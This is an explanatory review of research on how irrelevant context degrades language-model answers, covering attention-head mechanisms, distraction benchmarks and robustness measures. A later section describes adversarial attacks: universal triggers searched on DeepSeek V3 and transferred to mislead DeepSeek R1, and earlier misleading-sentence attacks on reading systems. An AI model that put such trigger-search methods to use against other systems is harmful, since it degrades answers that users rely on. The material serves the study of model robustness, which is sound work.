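*The Intrusion Pathway* investigates why the correct answer itself loses support. In the early and middle layers, feed-forward networks add information associated with a word to that word's residual stream. They do this at words such as "Computers" as well as at "Germany", where the information includes facts about the country. An irrelevant sentence left the information at "Germany" practically unchanged, so losing that information doesn't seem to be why "Berlin" loses support.

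Some attention heads then copy words from the irrelevant sentence to the final position. Kukreja and colleagues confirmed this by holding a head's attention weights fixed and replacing the value it read at one word with the value of another word. The head's output shifted towards the new word. When the prompt had no repeated pattern that allowed induction, copying by these heads fell to between 7% and 26% of its strength with such a pattern.

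Other heads, mostly in the middle layers, read the answer when the added text contains it. They gave that answer 19% to 27% of their attention and unrelated text only about 1%. People who argue that attention makes models robust usually assume similar filtering. However, the researchers chose these heads partly because they gave irrelevant text little attention, so the result doesn't describe a typical head.

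The filtering didn't keep the irrelevant text from affecting the answer. In another patching experiment, the researchers replaced the outputs of all heads in the middle third of the layers, at the final position, with those from a run without the irrelevant text. This recovered 41% to 90% of the lost logit in four of the five models (all except Qwen). But when they only blocked the same heads' attention from the final position to the irrelevant text, the logit rose by at most 0.17.

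Much of the harm therefore passed through these heads without their attending directly to the irrelevant text. The question comes after the irrelevant sentence, so its words can absorb information from that sentence in earlier layers, and a head that attends only to the question can then pick up that information. This seriously weakens the claim that attention protects a model by giving bad tokens little weight. Low attention to a token in one set of heads does not remove its influence, because the token may already have changed the representations of other tokens that those heads attend to.

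### Heads that lose support for the answer

The patch on the middle layers is a poor defence, because it also removed 45% to 87% of the benefit of helpful text in the same four models. Kukreja and colleagues therefore looked for individual heads that respond badly to irrelevant text. They gave each head h an intrusion score, which is the average over many prompts of

attention to the irrelevant text × max(0, support without it − support with it)

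A head's support for the correct answer, here "Berlin", is the dot product of the head's output with the learned vector for that answer. It measures how strongly the head directly pushes the model towards "Berlin". If a head gives the irrelevant sentence 30% of its attention and its support for "Berlin" falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the prompt adds 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.09 to the head's average score. The highest-scoring heads are called intrusion heads. In Llama, 17 of the top 20 were in the last third of the layers.

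The score guarantees that these heads lose support, but it doesn't determine where the loss comes from. Kukreja and colleagues split each head's output into a part read from the irrelevant text and a part read from everything else. The part from the irrelevant text promoted words such as "Computers" but had almost no direct effect on "Berlin". Support for "Berlin" fell because the other part, mainly from the question, contributed less.

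Competition for attention explains some of this. In Llama and Mistral, though, nearly all the attention that the irrelevant text gained came from a marker at the start of the prompt, and the question kept its share. The largest loss in these two models and in Qwen came from what the heads read at the final position itself, presumably because earlier layers had already altered the vector there. Part of the loss may come from the added length rather than the content of the irrelevant text, since the difference shrank considerably when the researchers used neutral filler of the same length as the baseline instead of the bare question.

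Patching the top 20 heads with their outputs from the question alone recovered only 18% to 24% of the lost logit in Llama and Mistral. It recovered more in Pythia, and 93% in GPT-2 XL with short texts. In Qwen, the patch recovered 74% with long texts, but with short ones it further raised a logit that the irrelevant text had already increased. In Llama and Mistral, at least, most of the damage must come through other parts of the model.

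None of Llama's top 20 intrusion heads is among the 36 heads that Niu and colleagues found for capital cities. Two random sets of these sizes would also share no heads about half the time, so the lack of overlap is weak evidence by itself. A clearer difference is that only 3 of the 36 are in the last third of the layers.

### Masking about ten heads

Kukreja and colleagues then tested a defence that needs no second run. They chose about ten intrusion heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, and excluded those that also retrieve answers from helpful text. In these heads, they blocked attention from the final position to the added text. If P is the part of a head's output that comes from that text, U is the rest, and a is the share of attention on the text, then

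output before masking: P + U

output after masking: U / (1 − a)

Masking the irrelevant text removes its contribution to the head's output and also increases the attention weights on all the other tokens. If the irrelevant text received a share a = 0.25 of the head's attention, those weights grow by a third.

The researchers selected the heads using simple factual questions and then used the same heads on four other tasks. GSM-DC and GSM-IC contain arithmetic problems with irrelevant statements. HotpotQA and PubMedQA contain questions about supplied passages, to which the researchers added unrelated ones. The table shows the share of lost accuracy that each intervention recovered, averaged over models of about 7 billion parameters.

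| Task | About 10 heads masked | 20 heads masked | Final-position state replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Average | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

Masking 20 heads recovered less than masking ten, probably because the larger set includes heads that also attend to useful text. For the last column, the researchers replaced the entire residual stream at the final position with the one from a prompt without the irrelevant text, at every step of the answer. In Llama, they did this at layer 30 of 32, when the model has nearly finished its computation, so it is unsurprising that most of the accuracy returned. The 97.6% confirms that the damage is present in that vector by then, but shows little about how it got there.

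The 57% for the mask is more informative but less reliable. The accuracies in the paper's appendix give 45.3% for PubMedQA instead of 63.3%, which would lower the overall average to about 52%. Recovery also varied. With eight unrelated passages added to HotpotQA, the mask recovered 58% to 83% of the loss, depending on the model, but with four it recovered nothing in Llama and made Qwen slightly worse.

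The samples may also have been small. On HotpotQA and PubMedQA, every accuracy without the mask is a multiple of two percentage points, as it would be with 50 questions. Many of the accuracies with the mask are not, so they may come from a different number of questions.

Masking also had puzzlingly little effect on the factual questions used to find the heads. With a mask of 20 heads, the correct answer's log-probability changed by between −0.02 and +0.06 in the four larger models, and long irrelevant texts made the result slightly worse in Llama. Yet the choice of heads seems stable. When the researchers repeated the search on each of the other tasks, they found at least nine of the same ten heads. The mask may work better on the other tasks because the added passages there do much more damage, but the paper doesn't establish this.

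Kukreja and colleagues tested the mask on these tasks only in base models, which have no training in following instructions. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama, the same selection procedure chose only six of those ten heads. A user would also need access to the model's attention weights and would need to specify which part of the prompt to block, because the mask can't distinguish relevant text from irrelevant text. When a prompt contained both an irrelevant sentence and a helpful one, blocking the heads' attention to both made the correct answer less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

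## How much irrelevant text changes language models' answers

Most of the experiments in the previous section measured logits, which can shift a lot without changing the answer. Several benchmarks instead add irrelevant text to a question and count how many answers become wrong. Models lose anywhere from almost none to most of their accuracy, depending heavily on whether the added text contains a plausible wrong answer.

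### One added sentence in a mathematics problem

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted one irrelevant sentence just before the question in each of 100 GSM8K problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question asks for Jessica's age. The added sentence compares Jessica's age twenty years ago with Claire's father's age then, which doesn't change the answer of 24.

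The researchers wrote templates that varied whether the sentence was on the problem's topic, whether it mentioned someone connected with a character in the problem, and whether its number was similar in size to the problem's own numbers or very different. The templates produced 58,052 problems, called GSM-IC. The researchers tested a sample of 4,000, or about 40 versions of each original. The table shows results for code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, with several ways of prompting it.

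| Prompting method | Original problems | With irrelevant sentence | Originals solved in every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example with steps | 95.0% | 72.4% | 6% |
| Worked example split into subproblems | 94.0% | 77.5% | 18% |
| Worked example as a program | 83.0% | 54.4% | 5% |
| "Let's think step by step", no example | 44.0% | 29.0% | 1% |
| Steps, majority vote of 20 answers | 96.0% | 88.1% | 30% |
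| Subproblems, majority vote of 20 answers | 99.0% | 93.4% | 45% |

The last column is a very strict measure, because the model fails a problem if it gets even one of about 40 versions wrong. The drop in the middle columns may also overstate the effect of distraction. Shi and colleagues selected problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. With the first method in the table, the model solved only 60.3% of ordinary GSM8K problems, so its 95% on the selected ones probably includes some that it barely solved. Any harmless rewording might have made the model fail some of those, and the study did not include a control for this.

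Selection can't explain why some sentences lowered accuracy more than others, though. With the first method, accuracy was 80.7% with an off-topic sentence and 63.1% with an on-topic one. Mentioning someone connected with a character lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 68.3%, while the size of the number made less difference (74.6% against 70.2%). Sometimes the model used the irrelevant number in its calculation. In a problem about soap that lasts two months, the added sentence mentioned a neighbour who buys shampoo every 10 months, and the model wrote that the customer bought soap every 10 months.

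Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. Including an irrelevant sentence in the worked example had a similar effect. With 20 sampled answers per problem, at least one was correct for 99.7% of the problems, so the added sentence usually made the right solution less likely but still possible.

### Increasing the number of distractors

GSM-IC adds only one irrelevant sentence to each problem, so it can't be used to measure how the harm grows with more. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, which controls both the number of distractors and the number of reasoning steps. A program represents each problem as a graph in which every quantity is a node and arrows show which quantities determine which others. The program first fixes the path from the given numbers to the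 answer, then adds quantities that the answer does not depend on.

In one example, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The question asks for the number of meat markets. A distractor defines the number of seafood supermarkets as the sum of the other three quantities. The distractor is true, mentions the same places, and has the same form as the relevant statements, but the model doesn't need it to answer the question.

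Yang and colleagues tested six models on 100 problems per condition. On problems with five reasoning steps, increasing the number of distractors from 1 to 15 lowered Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy from 43% to 19% and GPT-4.1's from 26% to 2%. Step accuracy is the share of solutions in which every equation is correct. Final-answer accuracy also declined but stayed relatively high.

They also conclude that distractors do more harm when a problem needs more steps. They model the error rate as proportional to m^δ, where m is the number of distractors, and estimate that δ for Grok-3-Beta rises from 0.11 at two steps to 0.49 at five. The five-step estimate doesn't fit the accuracies they report. With δ = 0.49, going from 1 to 15 distractors should multiply the error rate by 3.8. At five steps it rose only from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.13. The reported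 accuracies clearly show a large drop in accuracy at five steps, but the comparison between different numbers of steps is much less certain.

A small model could learn to ignore this kind of distractor. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on 30,000 problems with up to 15 steps. The table shows its step accuracy on new problems of the same lengths.

| Training problems | Tested without distractors | Tested with distractors |
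|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 82.0% | 35.9% |
| Few distractors | 67.3% | 64.8% |
| Many distractors | 82.3% | 78.0% |

Training with many distractors recovered most of the lost accuracy without lowering accuracy on clean problems. Training with only a few distractors lowered accuracy on clean problems by almost 15 points, which the paper doesn't explain. On problems with 16 to 22 steps, the best version reached only 18.6% accuracy with distractors. Adding a search guided by a second model that scored partial solutions raised this to 24.2%. All the problems came from the same templates, so the model may have learned to handle distractors only in this form.

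### Meaningless text in front of a question

Unlike the distractors in GSM-IC and GSM-DC, the pseudo-words that Zhang and colleagues put before benchmark questions contain no numbers that a model can mistakenly use. They made up 10,000 strings of three to eight random letters, removed any that resembled common English words, and drew from the rest to create ten texts of 10,000 tokens each. They put each text in a separate message before the question.

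The models answered each question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, twice for each of the ten texts. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA (short factual questions). The models answered without reasoning first, or with the lowest reasoning setting if reasoning could not be turned off.

For question i, let

Δᵢ = share of answers correct with the added text − share correct without it

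Over N questions, instability (introduced in the first section) and worst-tail degradation are

instability = (|Δ₁| + … + |Δ_N|) / N

worst-tail degradation = −(average Δᵢ over the tenth of questions with the lowest Δᵢ)

Here is an invented example with four questions.

| Question | Correct without added text | Correct with added text | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | −40 points |
| 2 | 30% | 60% | +30 points |
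| 3 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | +10 points |

The text had an effect even though average accuracy is 67.5% in both conditions. Instability is (40 + 30 + 0 + 10)/4 = 20%. With only four questions, we have to use the worst quarter instead of the worst tenth, so worst-tail degradation is 40%.

Both measures would be above zero even if the added text did nothing, because two samples of 20 answers rarely agree exactly. For a question that a model gets right half the time, the shares of correct answers in the two samples would differ by about 13 percentage points on average by chance. To estimate this noise, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly drew two groups of answers from the no-text condition, treated one group as if it had the added text, and computed both measures. They then subtracted the average result from the observed values. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, this reduced instability from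 4.6% to 2.4% and worst-tail degradation from 20.6% to 10.0%, so noise made up about half of the original figures.

The next table gives each model's range over the four benchmarks after this correction.

| Model | Change in average accuracy (points) | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.9 to +0.6 | 1.4–4.9% | 4.3–12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 to +0.4 | 2.3–6.2% | 7.4–26.2% |
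| GPT-4.1 | −0.9 to 0.0 | 1.0–5.6% | 5.4–22.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −5.9 to +0.2 | 1.2–6.9% | 4.2–27.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | −1.1 to +0.6 | 2.5–6.6% | 15.6–22.7% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −3.6 to 0.0 | 2.7–11.3% | 12.2–53.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 to −0.2 | 0.8–3.6% | 3.3–15.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −2.0 to +8.5 | 3.1–13.6% | 10.6–34.4% |

Irrelevant text changed GPT-5.5's average accuracy by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark, but its accuracy on the worst-affected questions fell by up to 12.2 points. Mistral-Large-3's accuracy fell by 53.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of GPQA questions, but by only 3.0 points on GPQA overall. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest instability, but much of it was improvement. Its accuracy on GPQA rose by 8.5 points after 10,000 tokens of gibberish.

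The noise correction probably removes too much. On GPQA, gpt-oss-120b's average accuracy fell by 2.1 points, so its instability, which is a mean absolute change, should be at least 2.1%, but the corrected figure is only 1.2%. Zhang and colleagues also measured the worst tail another way, using half of the answers to pick the worst questions and the other half to measure the damage. This gave a higher figure in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, and 61.7% for Mistral-Large-3 on GPQA.

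### Which questions change

The pseudo-words had little effect on most questions. On MMLU-Pro, the most improved tenth and the most degraded tenth of questions together accounted for 88.3% of the total absolute change. When GPT-5.4 was asked for 22 / 2 + 9 without the pseudo-words, it first chose 19, then worked out 20 in its explanation and corrected itself. With them, it chose 19 and wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. The pseudo-words helped when the model was asked which vowel has no vertical axis of symmetry. Without them it chose Z, which isn't a vowel, and with them it correctly chose E.

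Different models changed on different questions. The correlation between two models' Δᵢ values averaged 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. Sampling noise can't explain this, because Δᵢ values computed from two halves of a single model's answers had an average correlation of 0.73 on MMLU-Pro. The tenths of questions on which two models degraded most overlapped slightly more than chance would predict (0.09 against 0.05, where 1 means identical sets). Testing one model therefore barely helps predict which questions another will get wrong. But a second model would often correctly answer the questions the first got wrong, so comparing their answers could catch some of the errors.

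A model's answers tended to change more on questions where it was already unsure, but its uncertainty didn't predict whether the change would help or hurt. The correlation between uncertainty and the size of the change was 0.21, about half the maximum possible given the noise in the data. Ratings of how ambiguous the questions were didn't predict the size or direction of the change.

Contextual entrainment probably doesn't explain these changes, because the pseudo-words share almost no vocabulary with the questions or answers. Dispersion can't fully explain them, since even 10 tokens of pseudo-words caused noticeable instability. Longer text generally caused more degradation, but GPT-5.5's worst-tail degradation levelled off after 100 tokens, while GPT-5.4's kept rising up to 10,000.

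Longer texts also affected different questions than shorter ones. For GPT-5.4, the correlation between the changes caused by 10 tokens and by 100 tokens was 0.59, but between 10 and 10,000 tokens it was 0.08. A test with a short irrelevant text would therefore miss most of the questions that a long one affects.

### Reasoning effort and training stage

Letting a model reason before it answers reduces instability considerably. For GPT-5.4, switching from no reasoning to the lowest reasoning setting sharply reduced both measures and raised ordinary accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 81.2% to 87.9%. Raising the effort from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation further. At high effort, calculation errors had largely disappeared, but the model still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

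Asking GPT-4.1, which has no separate reasoning mode, to think step by step had a similar effect.

| Benchmark | Instability: brief explanation → step by step | Worst-tail degradation: brief explanation → step by step |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 4.3% → 1.3% | 19.7% → 6.4% |
| GPQA | 5.6% → 2.3% | 22.7% → 3.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.0% → 0.8% | 5.4% → 4.8% |
| SimpleQA | 3.1% → 1.7% | 11.8% → 7.6% |

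The remedy worked less well on SimpleQA than on MMLU-Pro or GPQA. Writing out steps can help a model correct an arithmetic error, but it doesn't help much with recalling the name of a football team. The small gains on Humanity's Last Exam may be a floor effect.

Irrelevant text can also change how much a model reasons. At high effort, gpt-oss-120b wrote 20% fewer reasoning tokens with the pseudo-words present, although its average accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. GPT-5.4 wrote slightly more reasoning tokens when they were present.

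To see when instability arises, Zhang and colleagues used MMLU to test versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, saved during training. They used 1,000 tokens of text and read the probability of the correct option directly to avoid sampling noise. Instability emerged gradually during pre-training as the model became more accurate. It rose further when the developers fine-tuned the model on example answers, although this changed accuracy only modestly. It rose again when they trained the model on preferences between answers.

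Two other models showed the same pattern. Worst-tail degradation rose from 13.7% in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B to 21.3% in the fine-tuned version, and from 24.5% to 40.7% in Gemma-4-12B. Part of the rise in Gemma may come from its accuracy increasing from 58.5% to 78.5%, which left more correct answers that could become wrong. That explanation doesn't work for Qwen, whose accuracy rose by only 1.3 points.

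### Unrelated text and competing text

Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA to compare pseudo-words with random real tokens, random web pages, and a conversation in which the model had already answered 20 other questions from the same benchmark. Every kind of text caused instability, and the earlier questions and answers caused the most on both benchmarks, perhaps because they most resembled the task. The ranking by worst-tail degradation differed between the benchmarks, with pseudo-words the most harmful on MMLU-Pro and the least harmful on SimpleQA.

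Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested the effect of irrelevant text's content separately from its length. The model had to find a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and repeat the code. Liu held the text's length and the statement's position fixed and changed only the surrounding text, which was either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or made up of statements of the same form about randomly chosen nouns. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code 96% to 99% of the time with 32,000 tokens of neutral text. Its accuracy was only 11% to 21% at 8,000 tokens and above when the surrounding statements had the same form.

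Nearly all of this loss came from statements that gave a different code for the same river. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models Liu tested were 97% to 100% accurate when there was no such statement and 25% to 52% accurate when there was at least one. The number of statements about other nouns explained at most 0.3% of the variation in the loss.

But a rival code contradicts the expected one, so it isn't irrelevant text. If a document gives two codes for the river and nothing indicates which is right, even a perfect reader can only guess. A model that split its probability evenly between them would halve the probability of the expected code, and Qwen2.5-1.5B reduced it to about a quarter on average. The experiment is therefore better evidence about contradictory documents than about distraction. It also shows that these models could ignore a lot of neutral text, and that similar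 wording alone did little harm in a simple lookup. GSM-DC's distractors don't contradict the evidence either, but the model has to work out which facts it needs, which is harder than matching one noun.

Liu also found that masking neutral filler at 32,000 tokens lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, although the same filler did not lower accuracy when visible. Some of the performance loss that Du and colleagues attributed to length may therefore come from the unusual gap in positions that masking creates.

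### Why related text may do more harm

One reason concerns the attention scores. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) analyses a version of dispersion in which distractors score almost as high as the evidence. If m of them score no more than d below it, the evidence can receive at most

w ≤ 1 / (1 + m · exp(−d))

The evidence gets 21% of the attention weight when ten distractor tokens each score 1 below it, but 84% when 32,000 tokens each score 12 below it. Related text shares words and subject matter with the question, so its keys are more likely to match the question's queries.

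Liu's measurements are consistent with this. The share of attention on the correct statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the text's length explained 2% to 8%. But in texts without a rival code, the attention share explained only 2% to 10%, so the share mostly reflected whether a rival code was present. Liu did not change the attention weights to test whether they caused the errors.

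Related text also contains details that a model can use to reach a specific wrong answer. In a problem about soap, a model can easily use "every 10 months" in its calculation, but it can do little with a sentence about shoe sizes. Random strings can only push a model towards errors it was already close to making. This could explain why the same related passages mislead different models, while pseudo-words mislead them on different questions.

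*The Distracting Effect* (2025) found such agreement between models in retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from passages found by a search system. Some models were more easily distracted than others, but rankings of passages by how much they distracted each model correlated very strongly. The contrast with the pseudo-word study is only suggestive, because that study correlated changes across questions instead of ranking passages.

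A better search system can return irrelevant passages that are more distracting to a language model. According to *The Distracting Effect*, the irrelevant passage that a search ranks highest is likely to be the most distracting. Re-ranking the results with a second model made the irrelevant passages near the top even more distracting. A better system removes passages that are obviously off-topic, leaving irrelevant ones that closely resemble an answer.

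*Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) reports that a model can answer wrongly when the search returns distracting passages along with the right ones. The model sometimes failed even when it received only the right passages together, so distraction doesn't explain every such error. The paper proposes choosing how many passages to supply based on how well each model handles long inputs.

Text related to the question doesn't always make answers worse, because it can show what type of answer is expected. The sentence about another country's language does this in the Argentina example in the previous section. Niu and colleagues found that unrelated sentences and random words slightly lowered the correct answer's logit in all their models except the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. A related passage can therefore be more useful than unrelated text, unless it also contains a plausible wrong answer,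 in which case it can be more harmful.

### Irrelevant text beside an image

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, tested models that answer yes-or-no questions about images. After each question, they added a Wikipedia passage unrelated to the image. In a second version, they introduced the same passage as a caption "possibly related to the image". The table gives results for MME, a benchmark that covers colours, counting, text in images and simple reasoning.

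| Model | Answers changed, plain passage | Answers changed, "caption" | Change in share of "yes", plain passage | Change in share of "yes", "caption" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 9.0% | 9.8% | −7.9 points | −7.4 points |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 20.5% | 33.4% | −16.8 points | −26.4 points |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4.3% | 42.0% | −2.8 points | −41.7 points |
| InternVL3-8B | 7.8% | 7.9% | −7.0 points | −7.0 points |

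Unlike the pseudo-words, these passages pushed answers mostly in one direction. Nearly all the answers that the "caption" changed in Qwen2-VL-7B went from "yes" to "no". Calling the passage a caption had little effect on LLaVA or InternVL3, so the label's effect varies greatly between models. The label also makes the text less clearly irrelevant, because a caption that may describe a photograph and doesn't mention a dog is weak evidence that the photograph doesn't show one.

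The plain passage tests distraction better, and its effect depended on the task. On POPE, which asks whether an image contains a particular object, it changed only 2.3% to 4.8% of the answers.

Wang and colleagues explain the drift towards "no" with the margin m, which is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". They found that irrelevant text changes it approximately to

m′ ≈ a·m + b

For LLaVA on POPE, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05, and this line accounted for 90% of the variation in the new margins. By this fit, the model keeps a "yes" answer only if m was originally above 1.05/0.55 ≈ 1.9, meaning "yes" was almost seven times as likely as "no". In all the models, flips were concentrated among answers with small margins, much as GPT-5.4 and the others changed their answers more on questions they were unsure about.

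The straight line could result from how softmax divides attention. If the original input keeps a share λ of a head's attention, the head's new output is λ times the old one plus (1 − λ) times the average value vector of the added text. If the margin is roughly linear in that output, then a = λ, and b depends on what the added text contributes. For LLaVA, this would mean the passage gets 45% of the attention. But this argument treats the whole model as a single head. In the text-only models that Kukreja and colleagues studied, much of the harm came from heads that didn't attend directly to the irrelevant text, so the real mechanism is probably more complicated.

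### Whether attention guarantees distraction

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) claims that attention inevitably makes models susceptible to irrelevant context, and that making models larger cannot fix fragile retrieval. Because softmax gives every token some weight, added text almost always changes the model's internal vectors slightly.

Irrelevant text can change a model's internal vectors without changing its answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, still found the right code almost every time among 32,000 tokens of neutral text. Results on most MMLU-Pro questions hardly changed after 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words. The answer changes only if the disturbance is large enough to reverse the correct answer's lead, and the softmax formula doesn't give the size of that lead.

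The guarantee also holds for LSTMs, whose gates never close completely, but not for attention with α-entmax, which can give a token zero weight.

All eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested showed more instability than the estimated noise on every benchmark, though in a few cases only slightly more. Reasoning reduced the instability but didn't eliminate it. The study dates from July 2026, so it doesn't cover models released since then.

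The evidence is mixed for another claim by Mohsin and colleagues, that failures grow with capability. GPT-5.5 was the most consistently stable of the models that answered without reasoning, and it had the highest accuracy of all eight on SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam. During Olmo-3's training, however, accuracy and instability often rose together. A more capable model can evidently be more stable than its predecessors, but higher accuracy alone doesn't ensure stability.

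## Tokens and image patches that capture attention

The irrelevant text in the previous section was mostly random or came from templates, but an attacker can search for the tokens that do the most harm. An attention head compares every query with the same set of keys, so a token whose key scores highly with all the queries can take most of the attention weight at every position. A model may give ordinary irrelevant tokens almost no weight and still be vulnerable to such a key, because keys like it rarely occur in ordinary input.

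### Misleading sentences and universal triggers

In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang attacked reading-comprehension systems by adding misleading sentences to the paragraphs they read. Aspillaga and colleagues later attacked BERT in the same way with the sentence about an invented "Champ Bowl". An attacker has to write each such sentence for a particular question. In 2019, Eric Wallace and colleagues introduced universal triggers, short token sequences that push a model towards a chosen output whatever text they accompany. The 2017 and 2019 studies tested systems that are now long outdated, but universal triggers remain a concern because attackers can reuse them on any input and share them.

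Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for universal triggers that mislead reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. To save money, they searched on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model without built-in reasoning, and then tried the successful triggers on the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The attack added text before or after a mathematics problem without changing the problem.

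V3 had solved 1,618 problems without added text, and the attack made it fail on 574 of them. R1 failed on 114 of those 574. The researchers checked these 114 by hand and found that only about 60% of the altered problems still had the same meaning. R1's answer was wrong in about 80% of those, which leaves roughly 55 valid successes.

They took three sentences from these, all unrelated to any particular problem, and added them to 225 new problems. They also tested a smaller Qwen model trained on R1's outputs. The table shows how many times more often each model made an error with an added sentence than without one.

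| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | Smaller Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| General financial advice | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Trivia about animals | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| Question suggesting a wrong number | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

The paper's main claim, that the triggers tripled the error rate, comes from the last row. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, and the smaller model's from about 2.8% to 8.0%. But this row counts a failure if any of the three sentences misled the model, so the model had three chances to fail. If the sentences had no effect and errors were independent, R1 would fail at least once in

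1 − (1 − 0.015)³ ≈ 4.4%

of cases, and the smaller model in about 8.2%. These figures are almost the same as the reported ones. Errors on the same problem are probably not independent, and the paper doesn't fully explain how it calculated the baseline, so chance may explain less of the increase than this suggests.

The single-sentence rows are a fairer test and show a smaller effect. The trivia had no effect on R1, although according to the abstract of this first version of the paper (March 2025), it more than doubles the chance of an error. The suggested number doubled R1's error rate, but only from about three errors to seven in 225 problems.

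A suggested number also isn't quite irrelevant, since a reader could take it as a hint. In one geometry problem, R1 found the correct answer, 61, in 2,346 tokens without the suggestion. With it, R1 wrote 16,420 tokens, reached a contradiction and answered with the suggested number because the problem seemed to point to it. R1 gave the added sentence too much weight rather than losing track of the problem.

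Responses also got longer. With the added sentences, R1's response was more than twice as long as its original in 16.2% of cases, compared with 9.9% for OpenAI's o1 and 6.0% for o3-mini. Some of this may be ordinary variation, because Rajeev and colleagues don't report how often the length doubles when a model answers the same unchanged problem again. They also didn't measure attention, so their results don't show whether the triggers work by capturing it.

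### How misspellings change attention

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether unusual tokens draw attention away from the rest of the text and whether that causes errors. It measures attention on text with random, non-adversarial misspellings. In 10% of the words, the researchers either replaced a letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard or swapped two adjacent letters. For comparison, they inserted fillers such as "um". The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, averaged over three samples of 1,000 problems.

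| Model | No change | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters | Fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4% | 72.9% | 58.6% | 80.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.8% | 51.8% | 42.0% | 70.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 27.6% | 20.1% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5% | 70.6% | 56.9% | 84.0% |

Fillers did almost no harm. Swapped letters lowered scores by 20 to 28 points here, but by only 5 to 9 points on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid with recurrent layers, lost as many points on GSM8K as Llama did, so the recurrent layers offered no obvious protection.

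The GSM8K losses partly reflect a flaw in the test. If a swap turns 25 into 52, the correct answer changes, and no reader could recover the original number. Among problems the models had solved before, 77% of answers became wrong when a swap affected a number, compared with 33% otherwise. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as the loss of irreplaceable evidence, but a model that correctly solved the altered problem would also be marked wrong.

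Newer and larger models also made more errors when questions contained typos. Over four benchmarks with 100 questions each, neighbouring-key typos lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy from 90.8% to 81.5% without reasoning and from 90.5% to 75.8% with high reasoning effort. Reasoning had, however, made GPT-5.4 much more stable when Zhang and colleagues put meaningless text before the question. A reasoning model can recheck a calculation, but it still has to work from the misspelled question. The samples are small, so the larger drop with reasoning may be due to chance.

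Zhu and colleagues measured the share of attention that went to misspelled tokens. With letters swapped in 10% of words, this share was 10% in Llama, 12% in Mistral, 19% in Gemma and 31% in Qwen. A misspelling usually splits a word into more tokens, so the misspelled words probably made up more than 10% of the tokens, and Llama may have given them no more than a proportional share. In one more direct comparison, misspelling the words raised the share of attention at the affected positions from 7.9% to 12.1%.

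The researchers argue that the damage comes from words breaking into unusual pieces rather than from the extra length, but their controlled test of this is weak. On 500 GSM8K problems, Llama scored 64.2% with neighbouring-key typos and 66.2% with neutral padding of the same length, a difference that could easily be chance. It also scored 68.2% with swapped letters, but only 42.0% with the same kind of typo in the main test. Splitting words into more pieces doesn't always lower accuracy more. In a test of Llama-3.3-70B, errors typical of scanned text split words into more pieces than swapped letters did, but accuracy was 91% with the scanning errors and 79% with the swaps.

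### Whether the shift in attention causes the errors

If diverted attention causes the errors, restoring the original attention should repair them. Zhu and colleagues tested this by running each model on the misspelled problem with the attention scores copied from the correctly spelled one. They also tried copying the token embeddings, and both together. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each intervention recovered on 100 GSM8K problems with swapped letters. A negative figure means accuracy fell further.

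| Copied from the correct text | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention scores | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
| Token embeddings | +56% | +25% | −27% | +21% |
| Both | +71% | +54% | +45% | −50% |

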